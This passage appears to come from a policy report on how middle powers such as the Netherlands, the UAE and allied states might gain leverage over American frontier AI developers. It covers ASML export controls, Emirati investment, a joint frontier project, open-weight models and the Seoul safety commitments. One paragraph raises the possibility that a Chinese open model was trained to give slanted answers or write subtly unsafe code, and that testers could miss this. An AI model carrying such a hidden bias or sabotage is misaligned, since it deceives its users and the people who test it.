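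In 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines, and the controls took full effect in January 2024. By April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese companies had bought before the controls. The Dutch did not agree to a general ban. Van Gerven (2026) reported in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* that they were still allowing servicing in China in April 2026.

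In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two mid-range ASML DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i, which the United States had been controlling. Trade minister Reinette Klever said, "I'm making this decision for our safety", according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024). The change left Chinese customers no better off. Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* describes it as the same rules under a different regulator, and notes that earlier Dutch governments had departed from American policy only on maintenance and repairs.

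The US government drove nearly every tightening of export controls. The Dutch influenced the timing and kept exceptions that were lucrative for ASML, which earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2025, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

### American parts and American law

The Dutch can't ignore Washington, because ASML depends on American suppliers. Its subsidiary Cymer, which makes light sources, is in San Diego and is directly subject to American export law. Two American rules also apply to machines that ASML assembles in the Netherlands.

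Under the first rule, a product bound for China normally needs an American licence only if American parts make up more than 25% of its value. Washington can lower that threshold, and in October 2023 it cut it to zero for some DUV machines going to advanced Chinese factories, so a single American sensor was enough to require a licence. The second, the foreign direct product rule, can cover a machine with no American parts if the maker used American technology to design or produce it.

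Congress is considering using this power much more openly. The MATCH Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

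A softened version of the act is now part of the annual defence bill, which a senior House Republican published on 8 December. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Sjoerdsma left for Washington on 9 December to lobby against it, before any House vote. Dutch lobbying may have helped soften the text, but so may American toolmakers and the White House's wish for calm relations with China.

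Sjoerdsma's earlier trip shows what the Dutch were bargaining for. He met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 23 June, judging by the dates in The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026), and they reportedly discussed ASML's sales to China. Foreign access to Anthropic's newest models was still suspended at the time, and Lutnick was the one official who could restore it. The Netherlands has the strongest chokepoint in the supply chain, but there is no public sign that Sjoerdsma linked ASML's sales to access to the models.

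### How long an embargo would take to bite

If ASML stopped delivering machines tomorrow, chipmakers would keep using the ones they have. Engineers need months to install and tune a new machine. An advanced wafer then spends three or four months in the factory, and packaging and server assembly add more time. The halt would therefore probably start to reduce the supply of finished AI chips about a year later.

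Even then, training would slow rather than stop. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. By that estimate, if an embargo immediately froze chip sales at their present level and nobody retired old chips, the world's stock of AI computing power would still grow by about 80% in the first year, compared with about 150% on the present trend. The embargo's real effect would be smaller, because sales would not freeze immediately and designers could keep improving chips without new machines.

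Withholding servicing would work faster. EUV machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a chipmaker's output could start falling within weeks or months. This explains why Washington is keen to stop ASML from servicing machines in China. But developers would keep training on the chips already in their data centres, so they would feel the effect more slowly than that of Lutnick's letter in June, which took effect within hours.

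Taiwan and South Korea have the same kind of asset later in the supply chain, where a cut-off would reach developers sooner. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) gives an older estimate that 92% of the most advanced chip fabrication takes place in Taiwan. South Korea has two of the three main memory suppliers. CSIS reports that memory has been so scarce in 2026 that prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter.

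South Korea may already have gained something from this. Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that the new defence bill exempts Samsung and SK's existing Chinese plants from its equipment controls. But American companies need the memory too, so Congress had a domestic reason to protect those plants. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence, which makes it hard for either to threaten an embargo.

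### The Emirati bargain

The UAE doesn't make anything as hard to replace as an EUV machine. Since 2023 the United States has required licences for selling advanced AI chips to much of the Middle East, so the UAE needed American permission to buy them. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the two governments announced a technology partnership and a planned 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the Emirati national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, leads the consortium with American partners.

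The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate, the data centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The White House said the UAE would also build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Two months before the deal, the White House had announced an Emirati plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That plan covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI, and such pledges often include spending that would have happened anyway.

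The chips came more slowly than announced. According to press reports in May 2025, the whole country could receive up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 for G42, with security conditions. Approving chips in batches lets Washington check how the UAE behaves before approving more.

| Part of the campus | Capacity | Position in early December 2026 |
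|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 megawatts | Construction finished, commissioning under way |
| First phase, Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt, including the first 200 megawatts | Under construction, at a cost of $30 billion |
| Whole project | 5 gigawatts | Planned, and likely to spread across several sites |

The first row comes from Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* and the rest from Reuters. The UAE has therefore built 4% of what it announced. The full 5 gigawatts would equal about a sixth of the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, and could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

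War has made the remaining 96% less certain. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains. G42 says the work is progressing as planned, but developers deciding where to put their most valuable models have a new reason to prefer Texas or one of the Australian sites discussed earlier.

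### Shares without control

The UAE also owns small stakes in companies that build frontier models. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, invested in OpenAI and xAI in 2024 and in Anthropic in early 2026. There is no public sign that these stakes came with a board seat or any right to decide what the companies train.

An investor can have influence without formal rights, because a company that hopes for more money will try to keep its investors happy. In a message to staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the prospect of investment in later rounds could give Gulf states some soft power over the company, but he still wanted to seek their money. This kind of influence would be hard for outsiders to see. It has probably weakened since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, because the company can now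 raise money from almost anyone.

The deal clearly gave the UAE access (level 1). The country got chips it could not otherwise have imported, and Larry Ellison of Oracle has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. Chatham House calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state", and credits it with using its capital, energy and location to win substantial concessions. But Chatham House also warns that a junior partner has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change.

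Even the UAE's access has limits, since the June directive made no exception for a government that had promised to finance American data centres. The campus also gives Washington more leverage over the UAE, because the $30 billion first phase would be of little use without American chips, software and repairs. The UAE has even less influence over safety. Its money has, at most, slightly increased the pace of AI development (level 4).

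### The four tests

The table applies Merchant's tests for a supply asset, described earlier, to both countries.

| Test | ASML's EUV machines | Emirati money, land and power |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Yes, for making more of the most advanced chips | No, since developers can finance and train models without them |
| Hard to substitute | Yes, probably for many years | No, because other investors and other sites exist |
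| Scarce | Yes, with one supplier in the world | Partly, since few places can supply gigawatts quickly |
| Credible to withhold | Barely, against an ally with its own hold over ASML | Yes for new money, no for money already spent |

The Netherlands passes the first three tests better than any other country could, and far better than Australia does with its minerals, but it does badly on the fourth. China should account for about 20% of ASML's sales in 2026, and most of the rest comes from the allied chipmakers that an embargo would have to target. ASML is Europe's most valuable company, and no Dutch government would lightly cut off most of its revenue. The United States could also respond by cutting off American parts, which would leave ASML unable to complete machines for any customer.

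For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the export control negotiations and concluded that ASML gives the Netherlands little leverage in isolation. This matters for other middle powers because Dylan chose ASML as the case where a chokepoint was most likely to work.

The Dutch may have had better leverage in their control over ASML's sales to China. Washington has repeatedly asked The Hague to restrict these sales, and each restriction required a Dutch decision. The Dutch could have asked for something in exchange, such as guaranteed access to frontier models. A threat to refuse would have been far more credible than a threat of an embargo, because ASML would have earned more from the extra Chinese sales. The UAE made a trade of this kind when it gave up its AI ties with China in return for chips. If Congress passes the MATCH Act,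 the Dutch will lose much of this leverage, because American law would restrict the sales whether they agreed or not.

### Why neither has tried to change a model

The simplest reason is that both governments had other goals. The Dutch wanted to protect ASML's business and their right to decide their own export policy. The UAE wants to become an AI power and would gain nothing by slowing down its own suppliers.

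Threatening to cut off supplies is also a clumsy way to change a model. Suppose the Netherlands refused to service TSMC's machines until OpenAI improved its tests for biological misuse. TSMC would suffer first, although it has no say over OpenAI's testing. Anthropic and Google would suffer too, even if their tests were already excellent. The Dutch would also need skilled testers, like Britain's, to judge whether OpenAI had done enough. Control over chipmaking equipment would be better suited to demanding a limit on the size of training runs, which concerns chips directly, but the US government would almost certainly treat that demand as an attack on its lead over China.

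### A threat that works once

The Netherlands has itself been the target of an effective supply cutoff. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips, and the shortage shut down Honda factories in Mexico. Within about two months the Dutch had suspended their order. Carmakers keep few spare parts, so one missing chip can stop a production line. AI developers and their government would have much more time to respond to a cutoff, because developers can keep using the chips they already own.

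They could use that time to start replacing the supplier. China has been trying since it lost access to EUV machines, and in December 2025 it began requiring its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment at home. But CSIS reports that China's lithography industry meets only about 1% of the country's needs. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* finds that China has been unable to reduce its dependence on foreign companies for advanced machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would only make Chinese rivals develop their tools faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, though the Chinese purchasing rule supports his argument.

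The United States would probably take years to replace ASML, though less time than China, because it already has the light-source factory, several large makers of other chip tools and friendly relations with Germany, where Zeiss is based. A Dutch threat could therefore do damage for longer than the phrase "works once" suggests, but the United States would retaliate long before it had a new supplier.

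An embargo makes more sense as a deterrent against a long cut-off. Winter-Levy considers chokepoints most valuable if AI advances quickly and the best models are far ahead of cheap alternatives, because the United States would then have the strongest reasons to restrict access. If Washington withheld those models from Europe for two years, the Dutch would have less to lose from an embargo, and its slow effects would have time to build up. The threat would be useless in a dispute that lasts 18 days. A Dutch threat would be more convincing if Taiwan or South Korea joined in, which is one reason some writers want middle powers to pool their chokepoints.

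The UAE can refuse to join the next funding round without provoking anything so serious, and it could refuse more than once. The developer would then look for another investor. The harder it was to find one on similar terms, the more the Emirati money was worth to it.

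## Building frontier models alone or jointly, or relying on open ones

The Netherlands and the UAE supply things American developers need, but both depend on those developers for the best models. A middle power with its own frontier model would not have to bargain for access (level 1). France, Canada and South Korea support national developers, but none of those developers has reached the frontier. A state could instead share the cost of a frontier project with its allies, or run open-weight models and accept that they are somewhat worse.

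### Mistral, Cohere and South Korea's competition

France's Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. No European technology company had ever raised more in a single equity round, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung led the round, with the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund as co-lead, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. Nvidia and BlackRock also invested, so Mistral has both American shareholders and European public money.

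Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year, according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The leaders' capacity is growing too, and if it grows as fast as the computing used in frontier training, which doubles about every six months, it will quadruple in the same year. A hypothetical rival with 30 times Mistral's capacity today would still have 20 times as much a year later.

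The largest general-purpose model among Mistral's latest releases in September was Mistral Medium 3.5. No good public measurement shows how far it trails the leaders. Andreas Liebl, a German AI adviser interviewed in The Recursive's *Back Europe's AI frontrunners and create a pull effect for everyone else*, puts the gap between the large European and foreign providers at roughly a year. That is an informed guess, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail by about four months. Mistral still has more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus and ASML, and many of them care more about keeping their data private than about having the best model.

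Canada's Cohere also sells mainly to companies and governments that want to run models on their own machines. In December 2024 the Canadian government committed up to C$240 million to help Cohere buy computing capacity in Canada. Cohere deliberately builds small models rather than trying to match OpenAI. Command A, released in 2025, can run on two advanced chips, so a bank with a small server room could use it.

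In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to compete to build national models, with a budget of about 530 billion won (US$380 million) and a target of at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. The ministry eliminated two teams in January 2026, when LG's K-EXAONE scored highest. One was Naver, the country's largest internet company, which broke the rule that teams must build their own models by using a component from an open Chinese one. Using the component was probably sensible engineering, since starting from someone else's model is a much cheaper way to get a good one, but the result is less independent.

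The United States Studies Centre in Sydney notes that France, South Korea, Japan, India, Switzerland and the UAE have all invested billions in domestic AI without producing a model comparable to the leading American or Chinese ones. It concludes that Australia should not try to build one.

### What A$5 billion and US$500 billion would buy

In *Unleashing growth* (2025), the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) asks the Australian government to spend up to A$5 billion over five years. The main item is a network of regional "AI factories", hubs that bring together researchers, companies, investors and computing power. The money would also pay for public computing facilities, worker training, national datasets, specialised models and help with regulation.

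None of this would produce a frontier model. ATSE argues that useful national models can be much cheaper, citing a Swiss open model trained on infrastructure that costs about A$70 million a year. ATSE expects about three-quarters of its plan's economic benefit to come from existing businesses adopting AI.

The larger figure comes from *The Moonshot* (2026), which the AI strategy writer Anton Leicht wrote just after the June suspension. He estimates that a group of allied democracies could build a frontier developer for about US$500 billion over four years.

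| Item in Leicht's estimate | US$ billion over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying parts of existing developers such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Renting or taking over computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
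| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht warns that his numbers could be off by a lot, but thinks they are the right order of magnitude. His estimate is much higher than the usual figures for training a model because those often cover only the final run. The United States Studies Centre cites a forecast that a single frontier run will cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. A developer also has to pay for failed experiments, researchers, and AI agents that write its code.

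At A$1.50 to the US dollar, the two proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| ATSE's plan for Australia | A$5 billion over five years | A$1 billion |
| Leicht's allied frontier project | A$750 billion over four years | about A$188 billion |

The allied project would cost almost 190 times as much each year, and Mistral's €3 billion would fund it for about ten days. Its annual US$125 billion would still be slightly less than the average large American technology company plans to invest. Brookings reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together expect capital investments of more than US$700 billion in 2026, an average of at least US$140 billion each. Leicht thinks the project could spend less than these companies because it would not have to serve hundreds of millions of customers while it was catching up.

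In a June interview with Tom Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that every six months of delay would add about US$100 billion to the price. At that rate, a project starting this December would cost around US$600 billion.

### Dividing the bill among allies

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) had proposed a joint project before the June suspension, on the grounds that no mid-sized economy could overcome the American and Chinese advantages alone. Leicht expects the core members of such a project to be the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would also be invited, but he doubts they would risk their security ties with the United States by joining.

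Leicht doesn't give each member's share, so the table splits the US$125 billion a year in proportion to each economy's annual output, using rounded figures.

| Member | Annual output, US$ trillion | Share in the core group, US$ billion a year | Share if all six join, US$ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 21 | 105 | 74 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 11 | 8 |
| Australia | 1.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Japan | 4.3 | – | 15 |
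| Britain | 4.0 | – | 14 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | – | 7 |

The core group would pay about 0.5% of its output each year, and the wider group about 0.35%. Rich countries have raised sums like this in emergencies, and Leicht compares the total to Germany's special debt packages. But at the core group's rate, Australia would pay about A$13 billion a year for a model that might never work. That is more than the A$5–8 billion that Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister in the Australian government, estimates Australian households and businesses now spend on AI each year (*Why Australia needs to turn compute into Sovereign AI*).

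Getting American chips would probably be harder than finding the money, because Washington could refuse to license them. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips if the United States blocked the sale. As the Dutch case showed, an embargo is slow and expensive for the country that imposes it. This threat is more believable because several countries would make it together and would ask only that Nvidia be allowed to keep selling. Nvidia would also lose from an embargo, so it might lobby Washington on the project's behalf.

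Washington could respond by offering individual members a better deal. For example, the exemption from export controls that Merchant wants Australia to negotiate might persuade Australia to leave. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their money and staff at the start, with no way to take them back.

Success would give the members access to a frontier model and control over its safety testing, but no say over how OpenAI or Anthropic builds models (level 3). It would also add another competitor to the race, which a government that hopes to slow development (level 4) should probably see as a serious drawback.

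Some Europeans hope a new technical method will let them build frontier models more cheaply. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, started an initiative to create European frontier labs, called *Leapfrogging our way to European sovereignty in AI* (2025). Leicht thinks such efforts are reasonable as one approach among several but unlikely to replace large-scale computing, because a developer with more chips can also test more new ideas.

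### The case against half measures

Leicht does not expect any government to pay for the full project, but he also rejects a smaller version. He argues that a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders, solves no important problem. Like Merchant, he thinks nobody needs a weaker model while the best ones are on sale, and that it would be inadequate once they are withdrawn. He adds that a follower cut off from the best models could no longer study or copy them, so it would fall further behind. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

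That warning is fair, because Leicht's dilemma leaves out the cases in between. The United States might cut off access for six months, or keep selling at double the price. A national model a year behind the best one would be a poor replacement for it but much better than nothing, and would strengthen the buyer's position in price negotiations. Leicht accepts some of this in *Import Imperatives*, where he suggests that European allies could keep a developer like Mistral as a shared fallback, as long as they don't force their companies to use it or convince themselves that it is about to reach the frontier.

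### Open-weight models as a fallback

Open-weight models give a country most of the benefits of having its own fast-follower model without the cost of training it. Charlton says the strongest open models cost about a third as much to use as frontier models. By mid-July 2026, open models were used almost as much as closed ones on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, so this overstates how common open models are in ordinary offices. But it shows that many technically skilled users find them good enough.

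The usual estimates are that open models trail the frontier by four months on Epoch AI's index and by eight to ten months on private tests. These estimates depend on models from Chinese developers, and a country that relied only on Mistral's open models would be further behind.

Running a large open model takes a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fills about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An advanced AI chip has roughly 200 gigabytes of fast memory, so the operator needs at least five chips to hold the parameters and more for the conversations in progress. A standard server with eight chips could handle this for a small agency. A national health service might need hundreds of servers, along with engineers to maintain them and software to connect the model to its records.

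The chips are still mostly American, but a country that already owns them can keep using them. Leicht points out that nobody can stockpile AI the way governments stockpile oil, because every answer takes computing power when it is generated. However, a downloaded model and a data centre of paid-for chips come fairly close to a stockpile. Open Forum's *In search of sovereign AI capability* suggests that Australia could get access to chips without buying them all, by approving foreign data centres on condition that they reserve some capacity for Australian use. That use could include training a national model if relations with Washington became much worse.

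Using Chinese models also raises security questions. The Chinese government can't switch off a copy running in Canberra, but the developer might have trained the model to give slanted answers or write subtly unsafe code. Testers can look for such behaviour but may not find all of it. Anyone can download the same model, so a defender who relies on it has no advantage over an attacker who also uses it.

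The bigger risk is that the supply of new open models stops. Developers might keep their best models closed because they would earn more that way, or because Beijing ordered them to. Existing copies would keep working, and users could still adapt them to new tasks. But a model that was four months behind the frontier when publication stopped would be about sixteen months behind a year later. The widening gap might not matter to a bank that only used the model to summarise documents, but it would matter to a cyber defence agency within weeks.

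Allies could publish their own open model to replace the Chinese ones, but Leicht doubts that Washington would tolerate a very good one. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he says that an open model only four months behind the frontier would put dangerous abilities within reach of terrorists and hostile states. It would also leave American developers just four months to sell each new model before a free competitor appeared. Washington's opposition would grow as an allied open model came closer to being a full replacement.

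### Carnegie's four worlds

How much a country loses by using open models depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment describe four possible worlds, based on how quickly the frontier advances and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives.

Carnegie's Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. The other three names seem to fit the remaining combinations as shown in the table below. The last column gives this report's inference about what each combination would mean for a government's choices.

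| World | Progress | Premium | Building, buying or adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Use a place in the supply chain to secure access; a joint frontier project is most valuable here, and hardest |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate for the upper tier; a joint project has more time to catch up |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adopt quickly, because competitors can get similar tools; building adds little |
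| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adopt well and buy from whoever is cheapest; small national models are affordable but rarely essential |

In Chokepoint World, a few companies have systems that others can't easily copy, and Washington has strong reasons to restrict them. Winter-Levy and colleagues think chokepoints are most valuable in this world, but expect them to help in almost every other world too.

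The premium on the best models can vary by use within a country. It is already small for many office tasks but large in cyber defence, where governments have had to wait for access. The United States Studies Centre reports that Australia got Mythos Preview about two months late. Australia could therefore buy the cheapest adequate model for its tax office while bargaining hard for the best one for its cyber agency.

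The two variables also affect each other, as Carnegie acknowledges. How much a four-month lag matters depends on how much models improve in that time. It could matter a great deal if newer models can find flaws that older ones miss. Faster progress can therefore increase the premium even if open models stay the same number of months behind.

### Adopting well and who keeps the profits

The case for buying and adopting is strongest if access stays reliable. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in fitting frontier AI into their governments and economies. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has made a similar case for Europe. A hospital that uses an American model to cut its waiting list benefits even though it had no part in training the model.

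Adopting AI takes more than buying subscriptions. Leicht told Reed that countries also need flexible labour markets, so that people can move into work that AI still does badly. A company that keeps workers in jobs that AI does better might avoid layoffs for a year or two, but then lose customers to a more efficient competitor and have to dismiss many more people. This danger is plausible, though governments would need to support the people who have to move.

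Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, thinks Europe will get "leftovers" if it gives up on frontier models. He argues that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. He says Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. Mensch would benefit from more support for European models, but he is right that owners set the terms, as the June suspension and the delays for foreign Mythos users illustrate.

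Charlton has a milder version of this worry. He estimates that of each dollar a customer pays a frontier developer, about 5 cents buys electricity and 10 cents pays for the data centre. Another 35–45 cents buys chips and other equipment, and the remaining 40–50 cents pays for software, research and returns to investors. Australia can supply the first two items but owns little of the rest, so its output could grow faster than the income Australians keep. He wants Australia to adopt AI quickly and build companies that adapt models to fields such as mining and medical imaging.

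This doesn't require a frontier model. A mining company could adapt an open model with its own geological data and own the result. Charlton's breakdown describes revenue and costs, and much of the money for research and chips isn't profit, so a country that spent A$13 billion a year to capture some of the upper layers could easily lose more than it gained.

Adoption deals less well with the problem of reliability. Ball himself expects the United States to license advanced models informally, with "no consistent rules", according to the United States Studies Centre. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* separates three risks and suggests a response to each. Developers might raise prices, so buyers need software that makes it easy to switch models. They might ration computing power during a shortage, so buyers should have suppliers in several countries. Or Washington might cut off access completely,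 so countries need secure local systems for their most sensitive work and a shared fallback such as Mistral. These measures would make dependence much less dangerous, but a fallback that is a year behind would not protect a country that needed the best model.

### Tying European factories to American models

Leicht also wants middle powers to give the United States something to lose. American companies can build models that design new medicines, he told Reed, but someone still has to test the medicines and build the factories. Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at this work. In a later essay, *Alliance Engine*, he applies the idea to European industry. Governments would encourage joint ventures in which American developers supply the models and European manufacturers supply the data and expertise. Each side would need the other, so neither could easily exploit its partner.

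Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, attacks Leicht's essay in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She argues that Leicht's approach would extend Europe's dependence from cloud computing to manufacturing. She rejects even the term "middle power" for Europe because she thinks it casts Europe as a supplicant.

Her economic argument in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) is more useful than the dispute over names. She argues that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on what each side could do instead. Suppose a German toolmaker has connected an American model to its designs, machines and customer records, and switching to an equally good model would cost €6 million. The American developer could charge almost €6 million more in total before the toolmaker would save money by switching. If switching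 cost €200,000, the developer could charge only up to about €200,000 more.

Caffarra doesn't trust contracts to prevent this, because circumstances change and long-term promises are hard to enforce. She also doubts that sensitive industrial data would stay in Europe. As a precedent, she cites European businesses that built on American app stores and search engines and then found that the owners set the terms.

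The comparison with app stores is only partly convincing. Two companies controlled the main app stores, and most of the approximately two million apps came from small developers who could not negotiate. A company like Airbus is a much more important customer, and several American AI developers compete for its business. It could also use open models. But Caffarra is right that deep integration would gradually weaken these advantages, since switching gets harder as a company connects more of its systems to one model.

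Leicht's proposals also conflict here. *Import Imperatives* advises buyers to keep their systems easy to move, but the industrial plan relies on each side finding it hard to leave. European companies could reconcile the two by owning the data, the records of how staff use the model, and the software that connects it to machines. The developer would still want access to European factories but could be replaced. It would probably invest less on those terms, and Europe would have to decide whether the independence was worth the lost investment.

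Much of the remaining disagreement depends on the size of the frontier premium. If an open model can run a factory almost as well as the best American model, Caffarra's advice is sound and Leicht's bargain gives away too much. But a manufacturer that uses an open model to stay independent could lose its business if its competitors use a much better one.

### Becoming indispensable together

In *Locked in*, published in November 2026, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, looks for a position between dependence and self-sufficiency. It describes two camps in Britain. One would accept dependence and negotiate the best terms Britain can get. The other wants interdependence, with Britain relying on more countries than just the United States and building technology that others rely on.

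IPPR doubts that Britain could control a chokepoint by itself, even with ambitious reforms. It therefore recommends that Britain work with other middle powers to manage dependence on American frontier models, so that their combined capabilities make them indispensable. Britain might contribute its model testers, alongside Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory and Australian minerals.

This is cheaper than Leicht's frontier project, because most of these capabilities already exist. It also suits all of Carnegie's worlds fairly well, since the partners could use the same assets to seek access to frontier models, better prices or a supply of chips for running open ones. Merchant's proposal for Australia also aims to make the country too useful to cut off, but it relies on one country's assets and Washington's goodwill.

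Pooled assets are useful in a dispute only if the countries that hold them will act together, and some would lose more than others by doing so. If the group stopped supplying American companies, ASML would lose its American customers, and Washington could retaliate by cutting off the American parts ASML needs to finish its machines. Britain might lose only some cooperation between testers. The Dutch would then have the strongest reason to accept a separate American offer. The others would need to agree in advance to share the losses, which would mean Australian and British taxpayers compensating a Dutch company for machines it could not sell.

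## Acting together: summits, testing networks and treaty proposals

Countries that want to act together first have to agree on what to ask for. Governments have tried to do this at AI summits since 2023, mostly by asking developers for voluntary promises. Signing a promise requires little of a company at first, so the best way to judge the summits is by what developers did in the following months. By that standard, the summits have had a modest effect. Several companies published safety rules earlier than they probably would have otherwise, but few other changes can be traced to the summits.

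### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) had predicted that the meeting would produce no new international regulatory framework but could be an important first step. This prediction was about right, since the summit's most useful result was the British testing institute that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced just beforehand.

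| Summit | Main requests to companies |
|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Publish safety policies and let governments test models before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Set limits on severe risks and publish a safety framework by the next summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | No new safety promise comparable to Seoul's |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Share data on how people use AI and test models in more languages |

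The requests became less demanding after Seoul. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes Paris as a commitment to accelerating AI, with little appetite left for significant regulation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. More countries took part in New Delhi, where development was the main theme. Officials discussed safety coordination at an event run by AI Safety Connect, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, but this placed no new duty on developers.

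### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best test of the summits because they had a deadline and included a promise that outsiders could check. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. The signatories included the leading American developers, Mistral, Cohere, Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu.

Each company promised to assess the risks of its models, set limits beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay within them. If it could not reduce a risk enough, it would not develop or deploy the model. It also promised to publish a framework describing all this before the Paris summit in February 2025.

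Suppose a company sets its limit at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, then tests a new model and finds that it can. Under the commitments, the company has to add safeguards that bring the risk below the limit, or stop. But the company itself chooses the limit, runs the test and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by March 2025.

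| Publication of first framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025, shortly before or at the deadline | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42, xAI (draft) |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia |
| None by March 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax |

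The three frontier companies would almost certainly have had safety frameworks without the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the summit, and the summit may have sped up its release.

The evidence that the Seoul summit had an effect is better for the six companies that published their frameworks in February 2025. They finished similar documents within days of a deadline, which is hard to explain as a coincidence. But the AI Act's duties began that August, so any of them selling a powerful model in Europe would soon have needed something similar. The summit probably brought their frameworks forward by months.

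The frameworks also vary in quality. Microsoft's and Amazon's cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and AI that works or does research by itself. Meta's first version covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's draft applied to unspecified future models, and the company missed its own three-month target for a final version. That final version may have been prompted as much by the AI Act as by the Seoul summit.

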